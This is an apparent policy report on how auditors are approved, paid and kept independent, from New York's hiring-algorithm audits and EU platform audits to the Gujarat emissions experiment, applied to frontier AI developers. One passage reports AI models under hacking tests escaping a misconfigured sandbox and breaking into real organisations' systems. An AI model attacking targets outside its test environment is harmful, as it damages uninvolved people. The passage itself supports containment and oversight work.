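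It is less certain how much the published audits make employers look fairer than they are. In the Cornell sample, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, which looks suspicious because auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market fall below that level. But *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024 and found that 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one audit contains many ratios, but the larger collection shows that plenty of employers did publish an unfavourable ratio. The interviews are better evidence than the ratios that some employers hid their results.

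### What the auditors did with the data

An auditor needs to know who applied and what the software did with their applications. The vendor often holds that information, but the law places duties only on the employer. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners, who said that vendors resisted handing over data and that non-disclosure agreements got in the way. One auditor called vendor cooperation one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules left auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

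With so little guidance, a dishonest auditor could easily have manipulated the results. One interviewee said it would be simple to pick rows from a client's dataset that gave "stellar results", though the auditors said they would never do it. The city forbids auditors to guess an applicant's race or sex, but interviewees said the practice continued, often based on the applicant's name alone. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly half male and half female.

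The city lets auditors use invented "test data" if there is too little real data for a statistically significant result. About 16 percent of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In at least one case, which is hard to blame on the rule, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit did not test the hiring tool.

Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same software. An employer may then publish an audit whose data includes few or none of its own applicants, even if it sets a different pass mark from the other employers. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same underlying results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. The pooling rule could explain this without any wrongdoing, but a JetBlue applicant who reads the report can't tell what it shows about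 JetBlue.

Missing data was the biggest problem with the numbers. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose the example above had another 100 applicants whose sex was unknown. If all of them were women and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 60 out of 300, or 20 percent. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 160 out of 300, or 53 percent. With the men's rate still at 40 percent, the true impact ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.50 to 1.33, so the published 0.75 would be unreliable.

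Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumes the missing applicants all belong to one group, which they accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28 percent. The second figure is more believable, and still large enough to make a clean result doubtful.

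Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made confident claims, although the city had asked only for a few statistics and not for certification that a tool was fair. One auditor wrote that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

### How the city enforced the law

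New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. This was an odd choice, because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved, let alone how much weight it had.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and found it ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had tried to complain by calling the city's 311 hotline. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth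 of the reports in Gerchick's collection.)

The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. City officials had a workbook for such reviews and could ask the city's technology office for help, but they used neither. The regulator was at fault for missing these problems, because the Comptroller's staff found them in the same audits.

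Even the better review could not catch an employer that used biased software and published nothing. The department had taken the 32 companies from lists of published audits that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled, so both reviews covered only companies that had published something.

Wright and colleagues attribute the department's passivity to the law, which they read as giving it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the law allowed the department to enforce it proactively, but that the department rarely did. The Comptroller's reading seems stronger because, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas.

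The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to record complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Without either, the department's lack of evidence isn't very reassuring.

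The department may now be in a better position to investigate. It has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and in September 2026 it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The City Council has separately ordered a study of how these tools affect employees, in *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). Connecticut's legislators borrowed from New York's law but left out the audit. Instead, employers there will have to notify people about such tools from October 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

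### The EU audits platforms it has named

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives companies less room to decide that a rule does not apply to them. The European Commission designates by name the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Companies can still dispute coverage, but only in public, as Zalando and Amazon did when they challenged their designations in the EU's General Court and lost in 2025. Designated services have had to undergo yearly outside audits since 2024, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes.

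Article 37 of the Act requires the platform to pay for the audit and cooperate with it. The platform must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their oral and written questions. It must not hamper, unduly influence or undermine the audit. New York's auditors had no such rights against the vendors that held the data. A large platform usually runs its own systems, so the company that must cooperate also holds the evidence.

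European auditors also have a much bigger job. They examine how a platform handles complaints, labels advertisements and gives researchers access to data. They must also judge whether it has properly assessed and reduced "systemic risks", including risks to fundamental rights, children and elections, without a measure comparable to the impact ratio.

A delegated regulation, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopted in 2023, tells auditors how to proceed. They must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which is high but short of certainty, by examining internal controls and running tests, including tests of algorithms where necessary. For each duty they reach one of three conclusions:

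- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks about the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements that would not change the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

The auditor then gives an overall opinion on the same scale. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same overall result as one that fails most of its duties. A reader must read the separate conclusions to tell the two platforms apart. If auditors cannot examine something or reach a view on it, they must explain why.

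The platform supplies the benchmarks it says it uses to measure its compliance, so a company that sets itself an easy benchmark will find the audit easier to pass, as with the frameworks in Illinois. An auditor who accepts a weak benchmark for protecting children could reasonably say that regulators, not private firms, should decide how much protection is enough. The rule is the main cause of this problem, but auditors are allowed to comment on a benchmark, so they have little excuse for not saying when one is weak.

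If the audit opinion is not positive, the platform has one month to adopt an audit implementation report. In it, the platform must explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or, if it rejects one, why and what it will do instead. New York has no comparable requirement. The platform sends the audit and implementation reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and publishes them within three months of receiving the audit, with any redactions it can justify.

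The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms audited some of the biggest companies, including Google and Meta (EY) and TikTok (KPMG). Groves and colleagues observed that the consulting firms selling audits under the European law had stayed out of the New York market.

The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million for the design of its blue checkmarks, the poor transparency of its advertising archive and the obstacles it created for researchers seeking data. The Commission had opened the investigation in December 2023, before any auditor had reported on X under the Act, so the audits cannot have prompted it.

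## Who may audit, and who decides?

New York's hiring law and the EU's Digital Services Act set conditions for auditors, but no official checks that an auditor meets them before the work starts. The company picks a firm and decides that it qualifies. Developers in Illinois will do the same. Older regimes give that decision to someone other than the company. For example, American accountants join an official register, and British financial regulators approve the firm that will write a particular report.

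### Registration: accountants

An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board before it audits a company whose shares trade publicly in the United States. Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The application covers the firm's clients, fees, quality controls and disciplinary record. The board normally has 45 days to decide and can reject a firm to protect investors, but it does not require an exam. Roughly 1,500 firms are registered, and many do not audit any public companies.

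Such a light check is tolerable because other bodies have already tested the accountants. State boards license them after a national exam, and they must follow detailed standards for what an audit involves. The oversight board later inspects their work. California's planned register of AI auditors has no such licences or standards behind it, so a buyer will learn much less from it.

### Accreditation: defence cybersecurity

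The Pentagon shares sensitive but unclassified information with tens of thousands of contractors, and it designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC) to check that they protect it. Contractors holding the more important material were to hire an outside assessor to test their systems against 110 security requirements before they could win a contract.

A private nonprofit, the Cyber AB, approves the assessment firms, and the Pentagon approves the Cyber AB. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Accreditation Body*, the Cyber AB must meet ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for organisations that accredit others, which requires impartiality, competent staff and consistent procedures for granting and withdrawing accreditation. Accreditation bodies from other countries must also assess the Cyber AB. The assessment firms must meet a separate standard for inspection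 bodies, ISO/IEC 17020.

The Cyber AB's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organization* sets out the entry steps. An applicant pays $6,000 to apply and another $15,000 on authorisation. It needs three insurance policies of at least $1 million each, a background check, a review of foreign ownership, and at least three certified people. Government assessors also test the applicant's computer systems against the requirements it will apply to contractors, and The Cyber AB says the applicant must meet all of them. Infosec Institute's *C3PAO certification guide*, from a company that sells cybersecurity training, estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 36 months.

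The Pentagon needed assessors before this system was complete, so it let firms start work and gave them 27 months to obtain ISO accreditation. The Cyber AB itself was not due to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17011 until the end of the 2026 fiscal year, nearly six years after the Pentagon hired it.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) examined how 11 assessment firms had gained authorization. The Cyber AB had approved all 11 without adequately verifying that they had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. For four firms it had not checked that the quality lead was certified, and for two it had not kept a signed agreement and code of conduct. The government assessors had generally done the security check properly. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that the 11 firms were competent, although these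 findings don't prove that any of them was incompetent. The Inspector General blamed the Pentagon for having no process to verify that the Cyber AB was applying the entry rules.

### Designation: medical devices

A notified body approved in one EU country can certify medical devices for the whole EU, so a single lenient government could undermine the system. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation therefore involves other countries in each approval. The national authority reviews the applicant first. A joint team, normally three experts from the European Commission and other member states, then examines the file and visits the applicant with the national authority. The applicant must correct any faults they find. A committee of member states makes a recommendation, and governments have 28 days to object before the approval takes effect.

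Designation covers listed types of device and technology, so a body that can assess wound dressings may have no authority over pacemakers. The regulation also generally requires product reviewers to have four years of professional experience, including two with the kind of device or technology they will review. Under an equivalent rule for frontier AI, auditors would have to recruit mostly from the companies they audit.

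Some of these requirements overlap with ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Under that standard, for example, the person who evaluates a product can't also decide whether to certify it. Accreditation under the standard may help a body show that it is well run, but it does not replace the joint assessment.

### Approval for each job: British finance

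Section 166 of the United Kingdom's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets a financial regulator order a bank or other firm to obtain a report from a "skilled person". The regulator can approve the firm's choice or make the appointment itself, and the firm pays either way. The person must appear to the regulator to have the skills needed for the matter in question. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) keeps a panel of vetted firms, sorted by subject, but it can also approve someone outside the panel.

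The regulator decides what the report must cover, and the approval ends when the skilled person delivers it. A skilled person who does poor work might not be hired again. This arrangement depends on officials knowing enough to ask the right questions and recognise the right expertise. It can also be slow. The FCA appointed the consultancy Promontory in January 2014 to review how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers, and received the final report in September 2016.

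### Industry accreditation: offshore drilling

Auditors of offshore oil operators check whether each operator does what it committed to in its own documents, which is close to what auditors in Illinois will examine. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in April 2010, American regulators required every offshore operator to write and follow a safety and environmental management system, which covers hazards, operating procedures and emergencies. At first operators could use their own staff for the audits. A 2013 rule required an accredited outsider to lead each audit from June 2015, although the operator's employees could still fill the other places on the team.

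Like the Pentagon, the federal safety bureau approves the accreditation body. It chose the Center for Offshore Safety, which the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, had set up in 2011. The presidential commission on the disaster had recommended an industry safety body separate from the institute because of the institute's lobbying. The centre also wrote the competence standards for auditors, which the federal rule adopted. This arrangement gave regulators the industry's technical knowledge, but it also gave the companies being audited influence over who could audit them. An accreditation body set up by AI developers would have the same expertise and the same conflict of interest.

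The table compares what auditors face under the five models.

| Regime | Competence test | What approval covers | Renewal | Suspension or removal | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public company accounting | Professional licences, plus a review of quality controls and disciplinary record | Audits of any public company | No expiry; annual report and fee | The board can suspend or revoke registration after disciplinary proceedings | About $500 to apply for a small firm, plus annual fees |
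| US defence cybersecurity (CMMC) | Certified staff and a government security assessment; ISO/IEC 17020 within 27 months | Assessments against the 110 requirements | Security assessment and foreign-ownership review every three years | A firm can lose its status, for example after a disqualifying change in foreign ownership | $21,000 in fees, plus insurance, staff and security |
| EU medical devices | Joint assessment of staff and procedures | Listed types of device and technology, across the EU | Yearly monitoring; full reassessment every few years | The national authority can suspend, restrict or withdraw designation | National fees and a process that usually takes more than a year |
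| UK section 166 | The regulator's judgment of the skills needed | One report on one firm | A new approval for each report | The regulator can refuse the next appointment | No general entry fee; the firm under review pays for the report |
| US offshore drilling | Accreditation against the Center for Offshore Safety's standards | Audits of offshore safety management systems | Set by the accreditation standard | The accreditation body can suspend or withdraw accreditation | Accreditation fees and staff training |

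### Strict tests leave fewer auditors

The EU tightened its rules for notified bodies after a scandal over breast implants that a French company had filled with industrial silicone. In the early 2010s, about 80 notified bodies could certify medical devices. When the new regulation began to apply in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified under it. Those 20 also had more work, because the regulation required stronger clinical evidence and manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale.

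The European Commission reported that by October 2022 these bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. Manufacturers were partly responsible for the backlog, since many had applied late or sent incomplete files, but patients would have suffered if the devices had disappeared. So in 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. To get the extension, manufacturers had to apply to a notified body and sign a contract with it during 2024.

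The number of notified bodies has since risen to about 50, so the strict test did not close the market permanently. But the transition that legislators planned to finish in seven years will take eleven, and many devices remain on sale under certificates from the old system.

CMMC had to cover many more companies, though estimates of the number differed. *CMMC Reform RFI Proposal*, by PreVeil, a software vendor that favours self-assessment for small contractors, suggested about 80,000. A Business Wire release from CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, gave 118,000.

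In April 2026 there were about 1,100 certificates and 103 assessment firms, according to PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update*. By mid-August The Cyber AB (2026) counted about 2,000 certified contractors and more than 110 firms, an increase of about 225 certificates a month. A certificate lasts three years, so keeping 80,000 contractors certified would require about 2,200 assessments a month, roughly ten times that rate.

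This calculation exaggerates the shortage of assessors, because most contractors did not yet have a contract that required a certificate. The Cyber AB counted more than 1,100 certified people. Each assessment needs at least two, so they could form about 550 teams, and each team would have to complete four assessments a month. That would be a heavy load, particularly since another certified assessor must review the quality of each team's work. The Cyber AB expected to have enough capacity by the end of 2028, but it has an interest in the programme continuing.

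### The Pentagon drops the outside check

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase of CMMC that would have widened the use of outside assessors from 10 November, according to its *About CMMC*. In a memo of 3 September, it told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts and open tenders, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Contractors must still meet the security requirements, but they now mostly assess themselves.

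Officials blamed the cost to small businesses, citing Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two figures are comparable, a firm would still bear about two thirds of the cost without the outside assessor. PreVeil estimates that the assessment alone costs $30,000 to $50,000. Most of the money seems to go on securing systems and documenting them, and the law requires much of that work anyway.

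Self-assessment is cheaper but has a poor record. A speaker quoted in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* described contractors reporting high scores that government assessors then lowered by 100 or 150 points, on a scale that runs from 110 to well below zero. The Cyber AB admits that its own self-assessment lacked rigour. It points out that IT staff have to report problems to managers who may blame them for those problems.

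The outside assessors, about 80 percent of which are small businesses, had spent money and often years qualifying for work that the government then took away. The Cyber AB warned that they might not survive another long wait for officials to rewrite the rules. An AI auditor facing an 18-month approval process would have to consider the same risk, because Congress could override the state law that created demand for its audits.

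Requiring fewer firms to be audited is a better way to save money than dropping the outside check. At a congressional hearing on 18 November, small contractors asked the Pentagon to label sensitive information more precisely so that fewer firms would need certification. One of them, Lyndon Lattie, runs a five-person company that was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an assessment and any repairs. He said the department's reform task force agreed that clearer labels had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies facing such costs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Illinois has similarly limited its AI audits to large developers.

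### Which model suits frontier AI?

Probably no more than a dozen or so companies meet the Illinois thresholds, so an AI regulator won't need assessors for 80,000 firms. But it may struggle to find even a few good teams, because one audit could require experts in biology, cyberattacks and the protection of model weights, and few organisations employ experts in all three.

A permanent accreditation body like CMMC's would be an expensive way to approve perhaps five auditors, and it would need a settled standard to accredit them against. Joint assessments like the EU's would have similar overheads, but would be more attractive if several American states required audits and wanted to recognise one another's auditors.

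The British approach looks like the best starting point. A regulator could approve the team for each of a dozen audits a year before the work began, which Illinois officials have no power to do. It could require Larkfield's auditors to add a biologist if the company's newest model had unusual biological capabilities.

Approving auditors would require officials who can judge technical expertise, and the Illinois emergency management agency was not set up to assess AI laboratories. The FCA, by contrast, has thousands of staff and long experience of the firms it regulates. Officials could also misuse their discretion by rejecting a good auditor to obstruct a company they disliked. Published criteria and a quick appeal would reduce both problems. Illinois could also treat California's list of designated independent verification organizations as a pre-approved panel. Its officials would then have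 to look closely only at auditors outside the list and at the needs of a particular audit.

Brundage and colleagues prefer an accreditation programme set up by the organisations that evaluate AI, with tiers and endorsements for specialities. Endorsing specialities is a good idea, and resembles the EU's separate approvals for different devices. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that firms lacking some expertise should subcontract or form consortia, which would let a small group of biologists contribute without mastering corporate governance. But a programme run by evaluators alone would have a weakness like the one in offshore drilling, because existing firms could write entry rules that suited themselves. A public body should at least approve those rules.

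The shortage of auditors also makes it harder to punish one. If only one team can competently test for a particular danger, suspending it could leave every developer without a valid audit. The EU faced this problem with medical devices and lets some certificates remain valid for nine months after a notified body loses its designation. An AI law would need a similar grace period, or the regulator would be tempted not to suspend a bad auditor.

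### Is it too early to approve AI auditors?

At a hearing in July 2025, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the state's proposed register of AI auditors premature. She argued that without objective standards and a professional framework, nobody could judge the auditors' quality, and a register would encourage inconsistent audits and distrust. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the hearing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records a similar complaint from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, which also said there were too few resources for AI audits.

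Supporters replied that the bill did not require anyone to have an audit. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on, and called the register a good first step. The campaign group TechEquity Action argued that a new field needs structure to grow, and that the register would help auditors develop common practices. The bill's author also accepted an amendment requiring auditors to document their claims about how well their methods work.

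The Chamber was right that a register cannot show which auditors are competent without an exam or agreed standard behind it. But standards are unlikely to improve much if auditors wait for them before doing any audits. In 2024 the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration made the sensible suggestion, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that auditors who lack agreed standards should show their work so that others can evaluate it. California's register will publish each auditor's operating procedure, which should at least expose the inconsistencies that worried the Chamber. The criteria for the state's more demanding designation are also due before the register, which is close to the order the Chamber wanted.

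One international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, already covers some AI auditors. Published in 2025, it sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A management system includes a company's AI policies, the people responsible for them, and the way the company assesses risks. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 would be useful evidence that Larkfield's auditors could examine how the company decides to release a model. It would be only weak evidence that they could measure the model's usefulness in a cyberattack, so a regulator should not accept it as proof of competence for the whole audit.

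### Auditors need a security test too

In 2026, AI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of real organisations. The incidents have been attributed to misconfiguration at Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models. Such tests are supposed to confine the model to imitation targets, but in a wrongly configured environment a model can attack a real target while following its instructions. Even an expert, independent auditor can cause harm through this kind of mistake.

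Besides the security assessment, eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)* requires background investigations of staff who take part in assessments, which would also make sense for people who might learn how a developer guards its weights. But the 110 requirements are about protecting information from intruders. An auditor could meet them all without showing that it can contain a model that is trying to break into other computers, so a security test for AI auditors would have to cover containment as well.

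California's law on independent verification organizations makes cybersecurity lapses grounds for suspending an auditor's designation, but it does not include security among the four criteria officials must consider before granting one, according to the text on GovBuddy. Those four are a minimum, so when officials publish the full criteria, they could also require an auditor to demonstrate its containment measures before it tests a dangerous model and again after any major change to the test environment. This would raise costs and might exclude some small evaluators. Still, there are few enough auditors that the state could afford to do the checks, and a badly contained model might attack the systems of people who have not agreed to take part in the test.

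## How can auditors stay independent of the firms that pay them?

A competent auditor may still write a false report if an honest one would cost it a client. Suppose Larkfield's auditors find a serious breach and consider leaving it out. Whether this pays depends on four quantities:

- *r* is the added chance of losing Larkfield as a client by reporting truthfully.
- *V* is the value of the future fees from Larkfield.
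- *q* is the chance that someone catches the false report.
- *P* is what the auditor would then lose, including fines, accreditation and other clients.

An auditor profits from a false clean report when the business it would expect to lose by reporting honestly is worth more than the expected penalty for lying. If an honest report adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing a client worth $10 million, honesty costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a false report has a 5 percent chance of discovery, the penalty must exceed $100 million to outweigh that loss. Few organisations that evaluate AI models could pay that much, and raising a fine beyond what would bankrupt a small firm adds little deterrence.

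The calculation ignores conscience, and many auditors would refuse to lie at any price, but it helps in comparing remedies. If *r* fell to 0.05, a penalty of $10 million would be enough. If the chance of discovery also rose to 20 percent, a penalty of $2.5 million would be enough.

This is also why the Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result achieves so little. Larkfield can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can pay in full for a critical one and hire a different auditor the next year.

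### Pressure on a dam inspector

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. It belonged to Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers. Brazilian rules required owners of such dams to obtain a declaration of stability from outside engineers, and the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had issued one for this dam in 2018.

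A dam's safety factor is its strength divided by the load on it, and the dam fails at 1.0. TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated 1.09 for one type of failure, while experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In May 2018 one of the engineers wrote in an email that the dam looked unlikely to pass, and predicted that Vale would pressure them by asking whether they would sign anyway. The engineers justified signing by using a lower threshold. AI auditors have few agreed thresholds, so a developer could pressure them in the same way.

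Brazilian prosecutors allege that Vale engaged in opinion shopping, choosing or replacing auditors to get a favourable result. They say another engineering firm, Tractebel, had refused to certify the dam earlier that year, and that Vale gave the work to TÜV SÜD, which also had consulting contracts with Vale. In 2020 they charged 16 people with homicide. Vale and TÜV SÜD dispute the allegations. If the prosecutors are right, TÜV SÜD could see from Tractebel's experience that it was likely to lose Vale as a client if it was honest.

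### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing how auditors are paid can make them more honest comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, heavily polluting factories there have had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a reform in 2009 and 2010.

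Under Gujarat's existing safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

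The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers put about half into the reformed system at random and left the rest to hire auditors as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
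- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which measurements the engineers would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's measurements matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

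Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories outside the reform, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56 percent of the back-check readings were. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to choose one that passes without looking too good, and for airborne particles, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks.

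The reform reduced the gap between reported and actual compliance from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed one. The improvement therefore came from firms reporting more honestly when their incentives changed, not from better firms joining the reform.

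Six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Honest audits changed behaviour at these factories, where Gujarat's regulator was likely to act on the results. The regulator seldom threatened to close a factory that was slightly over a limit, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

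The size of the average reduction is less certain than its direction. A few factories outside the reform had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Which part of the reform worked?

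Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part contributed, because they had too few factories to test the parts separately. They came closest with the bonus for accuracy, which started a year after the other parts. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling, then jumped when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed at the same time.

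The parts probably depended on one another. In the calculation above, random assignment lowered *r*, since a factory could not replace an auditor it disliked. Back-checks raised *q*. Better pay raised *P*, because an auditor thrown out of the scheme would lose more. But without back-checks, auditors could have kept the extra money and changed nothing. Even with back-checks, they would have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency if factories still chose their auditors. Random assignment alone would not have helped much if the fee had been too low to pay for the measurements.

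### India adopts the lottery

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since provided for the random assignment of auditors to projects in its national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025. The rules also create a profession of registered environmental auditors. These auditors cannot have family or business ties to a project's owner or have had a financial interest in the project, and they cannot review their own earlier work.

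Some audits may not go through the lottery, because the same rules let auditors take on audits that the project's owner assigns. The rules give auditors the power to enter the site and collect samples only when a government body assigns the audit.

The scheme lacks most of the other parts of the Gujarat reform. The ministry left fees to later guidelines, so owners may pay auditors directly. The agency that runs the scheme must monitor auditors' performance but does not have to repeat a set share of their measurements. If the guidelines do not fill these gaps, auditors chosen by lottery could still profit by skipping the work.

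If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. The law students Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur object in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (Law and Other Things) that companies will pay for audits that officials can set aside. They suggest that officials check a random subset of audits instead, which would bring the scheme closer to the one in Gujarat. But an official's power to overrule a lenient auditor is still worth keeping, especially when the owner commissioned the audit.

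The ministry gave the auditors more work before any had registered. In January 2026 it allowed them to visit factories and check that the sites meet pollution rules, which worried environmentalists, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape*. By June, the environment minister was presenting third-party audits as mandatory, according to the news agency ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). But the National Productivity Council, which runs the scheme, still listed application forms for auditors as "available soon" on its web page *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In its *Corrigendum*, the council also told applicants to ignore draft guidelines that it had put online by mistake. There is no evidence yet on whether the national lottery makes audits more honest.

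### Accounting after Enron

American accounting law lets a company choose its auditor but limits the other work it can give that auditor. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Early in 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Enron collapsed that December after an accounting fraud, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

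Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars accounting firms from doing several kinds of work for the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and valuing assets. An accounting firm may still give tax advice to a company it audits if the company's audit committee approves. That committee, made up of directors independent of management, also hires and pays the auditor.

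The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to colleagues after five years. A cooling-off period also bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or a top finance officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

These limits make a client less valuable to its auditor, but the auditor can still lose the audit fee if it upsets the client, and it can keep the same client for decades. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change audit firms, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Large accounting firms had told the Government Accountability Office that a change would raise first-year audit costs by more than 20 percent. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies to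 change audit firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases.

Research on factories that supply global brands supports rotating the individual auditors. In a 2016 paper, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations if one of them had audited the factory before, or if the factory paid for the audit instead of the brand that bought its goods. They also reported fewer when they had less training or experience, and when the team was all male. The auditors weren't randomly assigned, so differences between factories could explain some of the results. But the finding on payment is consistent with the experiment in Gujarat.

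### Which remedies suit AI audits?

Regulators should assign auditors to frontier AI developers, because no other remedy removes a developer's power to replace an auditor it dislikes. A developer would have to give a firm it didn't choose access to its most sensitive systems, so it should be able to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or poor security. The regulator should decide whether the objection is valid, since a developer with an unlimited veto could keep rejecting auditors until it got a lenient one.

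A central fund would also help, but only if the developer does not choose the auditor. The regulator could charge every large developer a levy and pay the auditors from it. American public companies already pay a levy to fund the board that oversees their auditors. Gujarat's flat fee would be harder to copy, because one developer might release six models in a year and another only one. A regulator could instead set daily rates and approve a budget for each audit, so that an auditor would not earn more by skipping tests.

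Paying auditors for accuracy is less suitable. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two good auditors might disagree about Larkfield's eleven-day trial. If their pay depended on agreement, each would have an incentive to guess what the other would write. An accuracy bonus might still work for simple facts, such as how many accounts can copy the model's weights.

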